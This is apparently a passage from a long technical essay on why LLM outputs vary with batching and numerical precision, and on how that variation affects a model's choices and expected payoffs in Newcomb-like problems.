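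The fifth was a 7-billion-weight model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In about 10% of its flips, the reference token was not even in the top 50 of the batched run. Small rounding errors are unlikely to explain changes that large. The exception matters because this model writes out long chains of reasoning, as most current models do, while the others are ordinary instruction-following models.

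The preprint's figures come mostly from small models processing existing text on two generations of NVIDIA chips. It also reports flip rates of 1.04% and 0.42% for two 7-billion-weight models, but their weights were compressed to 4 bits for the test, which changes the arithmetic. The preprint warns against comparing rates across settings. A model without instruction training makes uncertain predictions almost everywhere in unfamiliar prose, so it has many more small gaps than a trained assistant doing a task. Neither study covers the largest commercial models.

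### A few arithmetic paths

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty describe the effect as a small set of arithmetic paths, because a given batch shape always produces the same order of additions and so the same result. In their tests, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical statistics, including the number of flips, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three.

Their most surprising result, that batching had no effect at some text lengths, also fits this picture. The table shows how often batching changed the top-two gap, whether or not a token flipped, for a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B in bfloat16.

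| Length of text in tokens | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| 384 | 54% | 54% | 0% |
| 512 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 512 tokens, the order of additions happened to be the same for a text alone and in all three batches. Someone who tested only that length would conclude that this model always repeats. The paper presents this as a warning about measurement and doesn't recommend using such lengths as a remedy, since which lengths give matching orders depends on the model, the chip and the software.

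A larger batch does not necessarily change the output more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of one prompt on Qwen3-8B, decoded greedily in five different batches. With 8 copies of the prompt in the batch, the reply diverged at the 58th token from the one produced when the prompt ran alone. With 32 copies, with 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests, the reply matched the one from the prompt run alone. Because the test used only one prompt, it cannot show how often batching changes a reply.

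Because the batch shape selects one of a few fixed paths, a predictor who knew the shape could in principle reproduce the reply exactly. One who didn't could run the copy once for each path and see whether the replies agree. If the effect were random noise, a predictor could only estimate how often each reply appears. LMSYS ran one prompt on Qwen3-8B 50 times at varying batch sizes and got three or four distinct outputs, depending on the attention routine. There can be many more distinct outputs than paths when the batch changes during a reply, because the server may then switch paths at any token.

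### How flips add up over a reply

A flip rate of 0.19% per token adds up over a long reply. If each token flips independently with probability r, a reply of n tokens contains at least one flip with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 0.0019 and n = 500, this is about 61%.

| Flip rate per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19% (Qwen2.5-0.5B, float16) | 17% | 61% | 98% |
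| 0.48% (Llama-3.1-8B on maths, bfloat16) | 38% | 91% | over 99.9% |
| 0.98% (Qwen2.5-0.5B, bfloat16) | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's maths test can be used to check whether flips are independent. Their model wrote 256 answers averaging 119 tokens, and 197 steps flipped, about 0.65% of the total. Independent flips at that rate would change 54% of the answers, and 53.8% did change.

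A mismatch rate measured on one workload can still be badly wrong for another. Gond and colleagues' system, which regenerates tokens whenever a check finds a mismatch, did so 96 times in 4,096 replies to ordinary chat prompts on Llama-3.1-8B, so at most 2.3% of those replies contained a mismatch. At the 0.48% rate that Chu and colleagues measured for the same model on maths, about 60% of replies of that length would contain one. On long scientific papers, with replies of similar length, the same system regenerated tokens 3,351 times in 4,096 replies. In these tests all requests were available from the start, which keeps batches steady. When requests arrived over time, as they do on a live service, the system typically had to recompute a larger share of its tokens.

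Flips also tend to recur at the same places for a given prompt. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, none of the 1,000 runs flipped in the first 102 tokens, and then eight diverged from the rest at the same token. An average over many texts therefore doesn't give the risk for any particular prompt. A prompt may always produce the same reply if the top token leads by a wide margin at every step, but a single near-tie early in the reply may make the runs differ often.

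### Ways to make a run repeat, and what they cost

Processing every request alone would lose most of the speed that batching provides. Batch-invariant routines keep the batch but add numbers in the same order whatever its size. Thinking Machines Lab had to replace three operations: matrix multiplication, attention (which combines information from different tokens) and normalisation (which rescales values). The new routines are slower because they can't change the order of additions to suit the amount of work.

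| Measured by | Model | Cost of batch-invariant routines |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B | 42 seconds for 1,000 replies instead of 26 (55 before tuning) |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B | 24% to 55% more time |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three much larger models | up to 74% less throughput |

Some of this slowdown comes from unoptimised code, which LMSYS said caused most of its own slowdown. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) report deterministic matrix multiplication at 95% to 98% of the standard speed, but that is a company's figure for its own product and covers only one operation.

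Batch-invariant routines also slow down everyone in the batch. Gond and colleagues had a server handle 11 requests at once, of which only one needed a repeatable reply. SGLang's deterministic mode cut the total from 931 tokens per second to 415. Their own system, LLM-42, reached 911 because it checks only the requests that ask for it:

1. The server generates a run of tokens with the ordinary fast routines, in whatever batch is available.
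2. It then replays those tokens in a pass with a fixed shape, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. If all the tokens match, it releases them to the user. If one doesn't, it keeps the tokens before the mismatch, takes the replay's token at that point and discards the rest.
4. It replaces the stored intermediate numbers with those from the replay and continues from there.

In the tests without live arrivals, the system recomputed at most 11% of its tokens when every request needed a repeatable reply. In the prototype, each check briefly pauses all requests, including those that don't need checking. The verified reply comes from one particular order of additions, which the operator has in effect made the standard, and it is no more accurate than the reply it replaces.

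To save effort, Chu and colleagues check only the steps with a small top-two gap. These were 15% and 19% of steps on two of their models, and about half on the DeepSeek-style reasoning model. With these checks, every reply in their tests repeated. But they had set the gap threshold by experiment, so a flip at a gap above it on other text would go unnoticed.

Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch shape constant. Their system reads each prompt separately, then fills empty places in the batch with dummy entries during generation. It can still use most fast routines, because they give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch of fixed size. For a batch of 32 requests, one step took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary routines, 32.6 with this method and 88.4 with batch-invariant routines.

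Higher precision makes flips rarer, but the order of operations can still vary. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no flips in 32,640 steps of float32, which took roughly twice the memory and computation. Given that sample size, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 11,000 steps, and 4% or 5% of 500-token replies would then contain a flip. But the shifts were nearly a thousand times smaller than in float16, so the true rate is probably far lower.

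Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also trained a model to leave wider gaps between its top two tokens. The share of answers that changed with the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy on the maths problems also fell, by 2.9 percentage points. The remaining changes still occurred at gaps as wide as before. Because the training changes the weights, it produces a different model and doesn't make the original one repeat its answers.

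None of the methods that fix the order of additions guarantees identical results on different kinds of hardware. Alves and colleagues got identical results in all 10,000 runs on NVIDIA's H100 chips, but no matches between the H100 and the older A100. Their test compared logits as well as tokens, so a difference in the last digit of a logit counted as a failure even if the text was the same. They also traced some early failures to faulty memory and turned on error correction to deal with them. Zhao and colleagues likewise guarantee a match only with the same weights, hardware, software and division of the model among GPUs.

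### What operators can switch on in late 2026

The two best-known open-source inference engines both offer repeatable decoding but leave it off by default. In late November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labelled the feature a beta. Operators turn it on with a setting when they start the server. The feature works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware, whereas an earlier edition listed only NVIDIA's H100 generation and newer. The tested models include DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen and Llama models, and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

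As of early December, SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar switch for that engine. Its examples include mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. LMSYS had not yet supported these in 2025. The switch also covers sampling at temperatures above zero, with a seed of 42 unless the request specifies another. A request can set a seed without the switch, but the logits still depend on the batch. When LMSYS introduced the switch, it recommended using it mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it slows inference.

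On both engines, whoever starts the server chooses whether to use the batch-invariant mode, so a customer using someone else's server cannot turn it on. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that commercial services were still not deterministic in practice at temperature zero.

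## How often the variation changes a choice and not only its wording

Newcomb's predictor only has to forecast how many boxes a model takes, and the model can take the same number in two replies that differ in every sentence. The predictor may therefore forecast nearly all of the model's choices correctly even if it gets nearly all of the text wrong.

### From a text to a choice

To compare choices, an experimenter needs a rule that sorts complete replies into "one box", "both boxes" and "no clear choice", the last for refusals and unfinished answers. Two runs can then compare in four ways:

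| | Same choice | Different choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Same wording** | Both runs reply "I take only the opaque box." | Both runs reply "A", but the experimenter swapped the options in between, so A means one box the first time and both boxes the second time. |
| **Different wording** | One run cites the predictor's record, the other cites how much one-boxers usually earn, and both take one box. | One run cites the predictor's record and takes one box. The other argues that the boxes are already closed and takes both. |

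If the context is the same in both runs, the top right cell is empty, because the rule sorts identical texts into the same choice. Choices therefore can't differ more often than texts do:

probability that the choices differ = probability that the texts differ × probability that the choices differ when the texts do

For long replies on a shared server, the first factor, the chance that two replies diverge, is often close to 1, even with greedy decoding. The second factor, the chance that diverged replies end in different choices, depends on how evenly the model's probability is split between the choices. If diverged replies continue like independent draws, and each ends in one-boxing with probability p and two-boxing otherwise, the second factor is 2p(1 − p).

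| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Choices differ, if texts differ in 10% of pairs | Choices differ, if texts differ in 90% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 2% |

Real pairs may agree more often than this, because they share everything before they diverge. If they diverge only after the reasoning has reached an answer, the choice will rarely change.

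### Twelve ways to run the same model

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much the output of greedy decoding varies with hardware and batch size. They ran each of four models in 12 configurations, combining two NVIDIA GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two of the models were reasoning models. The tests included AIME'24, with 30 hard competition problems, and MATH500, with 500 mathematics problems.

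The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations in bfloat16. Accuracy is in percentage points, and length is in tokens per reply.

| Model | Accuracy, AIME'24 | Accuracy, MATH500 | Length, AIME'24 | Length, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 9,190 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 9,349 | 4,015 |
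| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 211 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 119 | 124 |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the spread on AIME'24 was zero for all four models, and the largest accuracy spread on MATH500 was 0.23 points. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits for each calculation. This used 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference and was almost as repeatable.

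The paper's abstract gives the largest figures as "up to 9% variation in accuracy" and a 9,000-token difference in length. Both are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was probably larger. With 12 results, that gap is typically about three times the standard deviation.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B often changed its wording on MATH500 with little change in overall accuracy. It produced more than one text for over 90% of the problems across the 12 configurations, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit arithmetic, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one point.

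A steady total can hide changes in individual answers, because one problem may go from right to wrong while another goes the other way. The spread gives a rough estimate of how often this happens. Let q be the probability that the model gets a given problem right in a randomly chosen configuration. Two configurations then disagree on that problem with probability 2q(1 − q). If problems vary independently, the variance of the accuracy is the average of q(1 − q) divided by the number of problems, so:

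share of answers that switch between right and wrong = 2 × number of problems × variance of accuracy

For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH500, the estimate is 2 × 500 × 0.0104², or about 11% of problems. The same calculation gives about 25% for the other reasoning model and 7% and 9% for the two instruction-following models. These estimates are loose because 12 configurations measure variance only roughly and some changes may be correlated. They also exclude changes from one wrong answer to another. Still, they suggest that rounding changed the outcome on far more problems than a one-point spread in accuracy would imply.

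On AIME'24, the first model's spread of 9.15 points is about what 30 tosses of a fair coin would produce. Many of the problems were probably close to the limit of what the model could solve, though it is unlikely that it had an even chance of solving every one.

Yuan and colleagues also sampled replies at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged the accuracy over many replies per problem, varying only the batch size and the number of GPUs across six configurations. On AIME'24, the spread in accuracy across configurations for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bfloat16 fell from 1.7 points with 16 replies per problem to 0.4 points with 64, and it fell for the other three models too. More replies would not have removed a difference in the model's underlying chance of a right answer, so rounding seems to have changed which reply came out on a given run but barely changed the odds. A choice probability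 measured on one server should therefore be a good estimate for another with the same settings.

### Why long reasoning gives a small difference more chances to matter

A model that answers with a single token can change its choice only if the two candidate answers are nearly tied. A reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens before it answers, and a near-tie at any of them can change the rest of the reply. Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens were often very close in probability in reasoning models.

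In one reported example, two runs of the same question diverged at a choice between "know" and "have". In the first run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, both had about 46.6%, with "have" ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. The choice of verb may not affect the answer, but it leads to a different sentence, which may bring up a different consideration and lead the model to a different conclusion.

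A change in length can also affect the result. Yuan and colleagues stopped the reasoning models after 32,768 tokens, so a run that was 9,000 tokens longer might have reached the limit before giving an answer. An evaluator would presumably mark it wrong even if the reasoning was leading to the correct answer.

Long reasoning can also lead runs that have diverged to the same answer. Two different derivations of the same sum should give the same number, and a model that checks its work may catch a mistake made in only one run. Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer to check against, so two careful runs that emphasise different arguments could still choose differently. But training may have given a model such a strong preference for one-boxing that it one-boxes whichever arguments it considers. Mathematics tests can't show which outcome is more common.

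### One greedy run against a vote of ten

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that a single greedy run misrepresents a language model, because the model is a distribution over replies and greedy decoding hides most of it. They accept repeatable inference for debugging and regression tests but object to making it the norm.

One study tested 17 models on four language tasks with fixed labels, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Each task came in its original form and in three altered forms: paraphrased, lightly edited, and rewritten to confuse the model without changing the right answer. For each item, the study compared one greedy reply with a majority vote of ten replies sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. It then divided the average accuracy on the altered forms by the accuracy on the original. For Claude, this ratio was between 0.79 and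 0.82 with greedy decoding and between 0.85 and 0.91 with the vote. The study reports that most other models followed the same pattern.

This comparison changes two things at once, because the second method both samples and votes. Suppose each sampled reply has a 60% chance of giving the right label out of two. A majority vote of ten replies will be right about 73% of the time if ties are split evenly, but a user who asks once gets the right label only 60% of the time. The vote therefore measures a different system from the one most people use. A fairer test of sampling would compare the accuracy of greedy replies with the average accuracy of single sampled replies.

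Another problem with the ratio is that it can rise when a model does worse on the original items. A model that scores 90% on the original items and 72% on the altered ones has a ratio of 0.80. If its score on the original items fell to 80% and its score on the altered ones stayed at 72%, the ratio would rise to 0.90.

It is also unclear why voting should help much on these tasks. If a model outputs only a one-token label, greedy decoding picks the most probable label, and a vote of ten samples would usually pick the same one. A large gap would have to come from text the model generates before the label, the rule that extracts the label, or some other difference between the runs.

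The general claim is sound, though, because one run can't show how often a model makes each choice. If a model makes some choice 1% of the time, a greedy run will usually miss it, while 100 samples have a 63% chance of including it. This matters most in safety testing. Joshi and colleagues report that rare harmful replies appeared only after repeated sampling.

The paper's abstract says that language models are not "fixed functions", but its first section describes a model as a fixed function from a text to a probability distribution. These statements are compatible if the abstract means a function from a text to a single reply. In that case, the evidence about sampling doesn't count against the first section's description.

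Joshi and colleagues also distinguish identical output from stable meaning. Citing earlier work by Atil and colleagues, they say that final answers, such as a multiple-choice letter or a number, are often much more stable than the full text. They also report, from the same line of work, that accuracy at temperature zero can vary by double-digit percentages between runs. These findings are compatible because answers may vary less than the full text and still vary a lot on some tasks.

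### The question matters as much as the model

How often a model's choice changes depends on what it has to choose. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (2024) describes a May 2023 survey that gave language models about 1,400 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In clear cases, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, most models generally chose the common-sense action. In ambiguous cases, such as whether to tell a white lie, most models spread their choices across both actions, although a few large commercial models shared a set of clear preferences.

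These models are now several generations old, so we can't infer from the survey how current ones would answer. But it suggests that a model's choice in Newcomb's problem might or might not vary between samples. The problem is ambiguous in that people disagree about it, but a model may still have a firm preference.

### What researchers have asked about Newcomb-like problems

Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems in December 2024. According to *Every Major LLM Is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal post from early 2026, they found that models that scored better on decision theory and on general tests were more likely to take one box.

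Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later produced a larger set called DTBench. It has 537 multiple-choice questions, according to Epoch AI, which publishes results from it. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 test attitudes, such as whether a model recommends one-boxing. The models run at each company's default sampling settings with the maximum amount of reasoning.

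In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the capability questions correctly. If a second run scored the same, each run would get 2% wrong, so the two could differ in correctness on at most 4% of the questions. A strong model can therefore reason at length, with a random draw at every token, and still give almost the same answers each time to questions that have a right answer.

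No such limit applies to the attitude questions. For these, Epoch AI records the share of a model's answers that match the recommendation of evidential decision theory, which doesn't measure how stable each answer is. Suppose two models both score 70%. The first always gives the evidential answer to 91 of the 130 questions and never to the other 39. The second gives the evidential answer to every question with a probability of 0.7. A predictor with a copy of the first model could forecast all its answers. If each question had two options, two runs of the second model would agree on only 58% of the questions on average.

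*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also measures agreement in choices. It judges how similar two AI agents are by counting how often their answers to Newcomb-like questions match. One question is whether two exact copies of an agent should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two agents that answered at random would match about 34.1% of the time. Because the measure ignores wording, it could also be used to compare two runs of one model. Both runs would need the same order of answer options, though, because the test shuffles them and a different order can change a model's answer, as Foster found with Gemma 4.

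### Single runs of Newcomb's problem

The tests of Newcomb's problem itself on well-known chat models are informal. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model tested took one box. Its author asked whether other phrasings, such as "would" in place of "should", might change the answers. Pilot tests suggested that models cooperated with a copy in the prisoner's dilemma less often than they took one box, though the two problems have a similar structure.

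One reader of *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* tried several models and also got one-boxing, but pointed out that this was "just one roll" for each. Another asked DeepSeek R1 twice whether a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't rest on experience) exists, and it answered yes the first time and no the second. The choice itself changed, though only two runs were made and their settings are unknown.

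The early 2026 post tested seven models: ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3, Grok 4, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. All seven took one box when asked for their "personal" answer, but Qwen3-Max declined to give a personal answer when the author returned to it. The author had used accounts with stored preferences for two of the models, but got about the same results anonymously, and noted that a rigorous test would run each model thousands of times.

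Seven matching answers, one from each model, are weak evidence that any of the models chooses consistently. If every model had one-boxed with a probability of only 0.65, all seven would still have done so about one time in twenty. A single reply is compatible with almost any choice probability for the model that gave it. Ruling out a minority choice more common than 1% would take about 300 identical replies from that model to the same prompt.

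The models were then asked whether their answers would change if the opaque box's prize were $1,001 instead of a million. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes, while the other four models that answered still took one. With the smaller prize, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only if the predictor is right over 99.95% of the time. At 99%, one-boxing is worth about $991 and two-boxing about $1,010. DeepSeek and Grok both calculated roughly these figures, but Grok still took one box.

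The problem had changed, so the switch is not evidence that the two models choose at random. The author also didn't repeat the prompt often enough to tell whether the models behind the four unchanged answers would give the same answer again.

### Separating sampling from wording

None of these Newcomb tests reports how often a model makes each choice when the prompt stays exactly the same, and none separates the variation due to sampling from the variation due to wording. An experiment could do so by writing several versions of the problem and running each one many times. Let p be the probability of one-boxing for each version. The total variance then splits into two parts:

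total variance = average of p(1 − p) within each version + variance of p between versions

Suppose a model takes one box 90% of the time with one wording and 50% of the time with another, and each wording is used in half the runs. It takes one box in 70% of all runs, and the total variance is 0.21, of which 0.17 comes from sampling and 0.04 from wording. If the rates were 100% and 40% instead, the overall rate would still be 70%, but sampling would contribute 0.12 and wording 0.09.

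A predictor who knew the exact prompt could allow for the wording but would still face the sampling variation. In the second case, a predictor who always forecast the more likely choice for each version would be right every time with the first wording and 60% of the time with the second. Foster's experiments with two-letter games combine repeated runs with different prompt orders, and the same design could be used for Newcomb's problem. Running ten versions 300 times each would take 3,000 replies per model.

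## What randomising is worth in Newcomb-like problems

Suppose such an experiment shows that a model takes one box 90% of the time. Whether it earns more or less than a model that always takes one box depends on how the predictor treats agents that randomise, which the usual story doesn't specify. In that story, every agent is either a one-boxer or a two-boxer, but this model is neither until the program samples its tokens.

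### Payoffs under four rules

Both options include the opaque box, so the agent always receives whatever is in it. The extra $1,000 comes only when the agent takes both boxes, which has probability 1 − p. If f is the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box, then:

expected payoff = $1,000,000 × f + $1,000 × (1 − p)

The second term is never more than $1,000, so the payoff depends mostly on f, which depends on the predictor's rule. The table compares four rules.

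| The predictor fills the opaque box | p = 0 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| if p is at least 1/2 | $1,000 | $600 | $1,000,500 | $1,000,100 | $1,000,010 | $1,000,000 |
| with probability p | $1,000 | $400,600 | $500,500 | $900,100 | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| if at least two of three test runs take one box | $1,000 | $352,600 | $500,500 | $972,100 | $999,712 | $1,000,000 |
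| only if p is exactly 1 | $1,000 | $600 | $500 | $100 | $10 | $1,000,000 |

Neal mentions the threshold of 1/2 as a way to define a correct prediction when the predictor can observe p. Under this rule the best policy is p = 1/2, which pays $1,000,500, because the predictor treats an agent that one-boxes half the time the same as one that always does. At p = 0.49 the payoff drops to $510.

The rule of filling the box with probability p comes from Aaronson, in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, a blog post of November 2005. Aaronson wanted to show that an agent can't escape the paradox by flipping a coin. If the predictor's draw is independent of the agent's, there are four possible outcomes:

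- The box is full and the agent takes one box: probability p², payoff $1,000,000
- The box is full and the agent takes both: probability p(1 − p), payoff $1,001,000
- The box is empty and the agent takes one box: probability p(1 − p), payoff $0
- The box is empty and the agent takes both: probability (1 − p)², payoff $1,000

The weighted sum simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p). This is highest at p = 1, and every percentage point of two-boxing costs $9,990. When a reader objected that nobody can predict a coin with certainty, Aaronson replied that the predictor only needs to know the probability to set the expected payoff.

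Changing the temperature can therefore change the expected payoff a lot, even when the weights stay the same. In the earlier invented example, the model always took one box under greedy decoding, but did so 40% of the time when sampling at T = 1. Under Aaronson's rule, switching from greedy decoding to T = 1 would cut the expected payoff from $1,000,000 to $400,600.

### A copy with its own seed, and a copy with the same seed

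A predictor that has a copy of a sampled model but not its seed can follow Aaronson's rule without knowing p. It runs the copy once on the same context and fills the box if the copy takes only one box, which happens with probability p.

If the predictor also has the seed, and rounding differences don't interfere, the copy makes the same draws as the original and the prediction is always right. The expected payoff is still $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), but the outcomes are different. For a model with p = 0.8:

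| Payoff | Copy with its own seed | Copy with the same seed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | 16% | never |
| $1,000,000 | 64% | 80% |
| $1,000 | 4% | 20% |
| $0 | 16% | never |
| Expected payoff | $800,200 | $800,200 |

In Newcomb's problem, hiding the seed from the predictor does not change the agent's average payoff, because the agent takes the opaque box whether or not it also takes the clear one. The average depends only on how often the opaque box is full and how often the agent takes the clear one, not on whether these happen on the same occasions. Hiding the seed does bring back the chance of leaving with nothing.

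People can also randomise in ways that a good enough predictor could foresee. Neal's example is someone who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She probably doesn't know the answer until she does the sum, so the choice is random from her point of view, but a predictor that simulated her thoughts would do the same sum. A pseudorandom generator with a known seed is predictable in the same way.

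### A predictor that runs several copies

A more careful predictor might run the copy several times and go with the majority. Neal analyses this for a predictor whose simulations of a person are imperfect, but considers only variation that comes from the person deliberately randomising. He uses three simulations, each of which takes one box with probability p.

At least two of the three take one box with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. If p is very close to 1, the majority almost never takes two boxes, because at least two of the three draws would have to do so. But the agent gains $1,000 whenever its own draw takes two boxes, so a small chance of two-boxing raises the expected payoff. That payoff is highest when 6p(1 − p) = 1/1,000, which gives p = 0.99983 and an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box.

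The gain grows with the number of runs. The same calculation for larger odd numbers gives:

| Independent runs of the copy | Best p | Gain over always taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 3 | 0.9998 | $0.08 |
| 11 | 0.95 | $45 |
| 101 | 0.70 | $287 |
| p known exactly | 0.5 | $500 |

Aaronson's rule and the threshold rule are the two ends of one scale. When the predictor runs a single copy, the expected large prize falls in proportion to the probability of two-boxing. An agent can gain more by sometimes two-boxing when the predictor measures p more precisely and only checks whether it is above one half. The gains are tiny compared with a million dollars because the clear box holds so little. If the large prize were $10,000, the majority-of-three predictor would allow a gain of $8.43, and one that knew p exactly would allow $500, or 5% of the prize.

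Neal also asks whether the participants themselves would want to randomise. He assumes that a good simulation of a person would be conscious and could not tell that it was a simulation. Someone deliberating about the boxes should then consider it equally likely that she is the real participant or any of the three simulated ones. He also assumes that she wants the real participant to get the money, and that the others will randomise with the same probability as she does. Taking one box has two effects:

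1. With probability 1/4 she is the real participant, and taking one box loses $1,000.
2. With probability 3/4 she is a simulation. Her choice then matters only if the other two simulations split, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and in that case taking one box gains the real participant $1,000,000.

The expected loss and gain are equal at p = 0.99983, the same value as before. This value is also stable, because two-boxing looks better at any higher p and one-boxing looks better at any lower p. With only one simulation, her choice as a simulation always matters, so even causal decision theory recommends one-boxing.

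Neal takes the eight cents to refute the idea that a real participant and her simulations are the same person, who must always make the same choice. That conclusion depends on the draws being independent. If all three simulations and the original used the same seed, they would all make the same choice, the majority of three would match a single run, and the best p would be 1 again.

### Nozick's rule against randomising

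Nozick dealt with randomisers in the first endnote of his 1969 paper. If the predictor expects the agent to randomise consciously, for example by flipping a coin, it leaves the opaque box empty. Under this rule, the harshest of the four, an agent that takes only the opaque box with probability p = 0.99 almost always gets nothing and averages $10.

Some later versions drop the word "consciously". *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* (Weber, 2016) applies the rule to any choice that comes from a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over complete plans. Read literally, this version rules out the million for every language model that samples without truncation, because such a model's p is never exactly 1. A predictor could apply it without examining the model. If truncation removed the two-box replies, a model with the same weights would get the million. Nozick's own wording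 might not apply to a sampled model, depending on whether the draws count as the model's own strategy.

The literal rule would also be very hard to apply. No number of test runs can distinguish a p of 0.999999999 from a p of 1, so the predictor would have to read the model's probabilities and account for every possible reply. A predictor with a more practical rule might fill the box whenever p is at least 0.99. The best policy would then be p = 0.99, for a gain of $10. In general, a cut-off of c allows a gain of $1,000 × (1 − c), so a high but achievable cut-off would discourage randomising almost as well as Nozick's rule.

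Neal objects that the rule against randomising is unmotivated. He compares it to stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating, and finds it odd to forbid a kind of strategy that people commonly use in games. But he thinks most discussions can ignore the issue, because people facing the standard problem typically have no reason to randomise. The issue is harder to ignore for language models, which usually randomise whether or not they have a reason to.

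The comparison with logarithms is not quite fair to Nozick, though. Caspar Oesterheld, discussing similar cases, distinguishes an agent's distribution over actions, which is part of its behaviour, from the calculations it uses. Over many runs, two agents will behave differently if their values of p differ, but not if they only reach the same p by different calculations. So a predictor that responds to p is responding to what the agent does. Nozick's rule is strange because it penalises a one-in-a-billion chance of two-boxing as heavily as an even chance.

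Weber shows how much the rule can affect a formal argument. In his game version of the problem, the predictor first fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the agent then chooses a probability of taking both boxes. The agent assigns probability b to the predictor being able to see this strategy afterwards and change the box's contents to match the rule.

Under Nozick's rule, if the predictor gets this second move, it empties the box whenever the agent randomises at all. An agent that randomises therefore does no better with the opaque box than one that always takes both, and it sometimes forgoes the $1,000. Always taking both beats randomising by $1,000 × p, whatever b is. That leaves only the two pure strategies, and always taking one box is at least as good as always taking both when b is at least 1/1,000, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

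Weber's result about randomising depends on that rule. If the predictor used its second move to fill the box whenever p was at least 1/2, an agent that flipped a fair coin would earn $500 more than one that always took one box, for every value of b. It would also earn more than one that always took both boxes whenever b was above 1/2,000. The game also differs from the standard problem in that the predictor may be able to act after the agent has chosen. Weber accepts that b is unrelated to the predictor's accuracy in the standard problem.

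### Choosing p before or after the prediction

The payoffs above are for policies that the predictor takes into account. Once the boxes are closed, f is fixed, and changing p affects only the $1,000 term. Causal decision theory then recommends p = 0 under all four rules. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's p as evidence about f, so it recommends p = 1 under Aaronson's rule, as Neal points out. The two theories therefore disagree just as they do in the problem without randomising.

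Under the threshold rule, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box with probability p = 1/2, but this can be hard to stick to. Neal imagines a population in which half the people take one box with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and a predictor that can tell the groups apart perfectly. Someone who has decided on 0.8 can infer that her opaque box is full. The result of her random draw then gives no further evidence about the box, and even an evidential reasoner would see that taking both is worth $1,000 more. But if she ignores the draw and takes both for that reason, she was never really an agent with p = 0.8, and a predictor good enough to classify her would probably have noticed.

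The timing is different when a company chooses a model's weights and temperature before the predictor obtains a copy. The company's choice then causes the prediction, so even a causal reasoner there should pick p by the table. A reader of Aaronson's post made a similar point by comparing the agent's free choice to choosing a circuit and then handing it to the predictor. Handing over a circuit that takes one box is plainly better, and Aaronson agreed.

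### Death in Damascus

Newcomb's predictor rewards agents for being predictable one-boxers. In the Death in Damascus problem, being predicted harms the agent. A traveller can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and Death is waiting in the city where it has predicted he will be. *Death in Damascus*, an online introduction to the problem, explains that a traveller who notices himself deciding to stay concludes that Aleppo would have been safe, and one who notices himself leaving concludes the same about Damascus.

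Now the traveller survives only if the prediction and the choice differ, so it matters a great deal whether the predictor has the seed. Let p be the probability that the traveller goes to Aleppo:

| How Death picks a city | Chance of survival, p = 1 | Chance of survival, p = 0.6 | Chance of survival, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the traveller's more likely city | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| Runs a copy of the traveller once, with its own seed | 0% | 48% | 50% |
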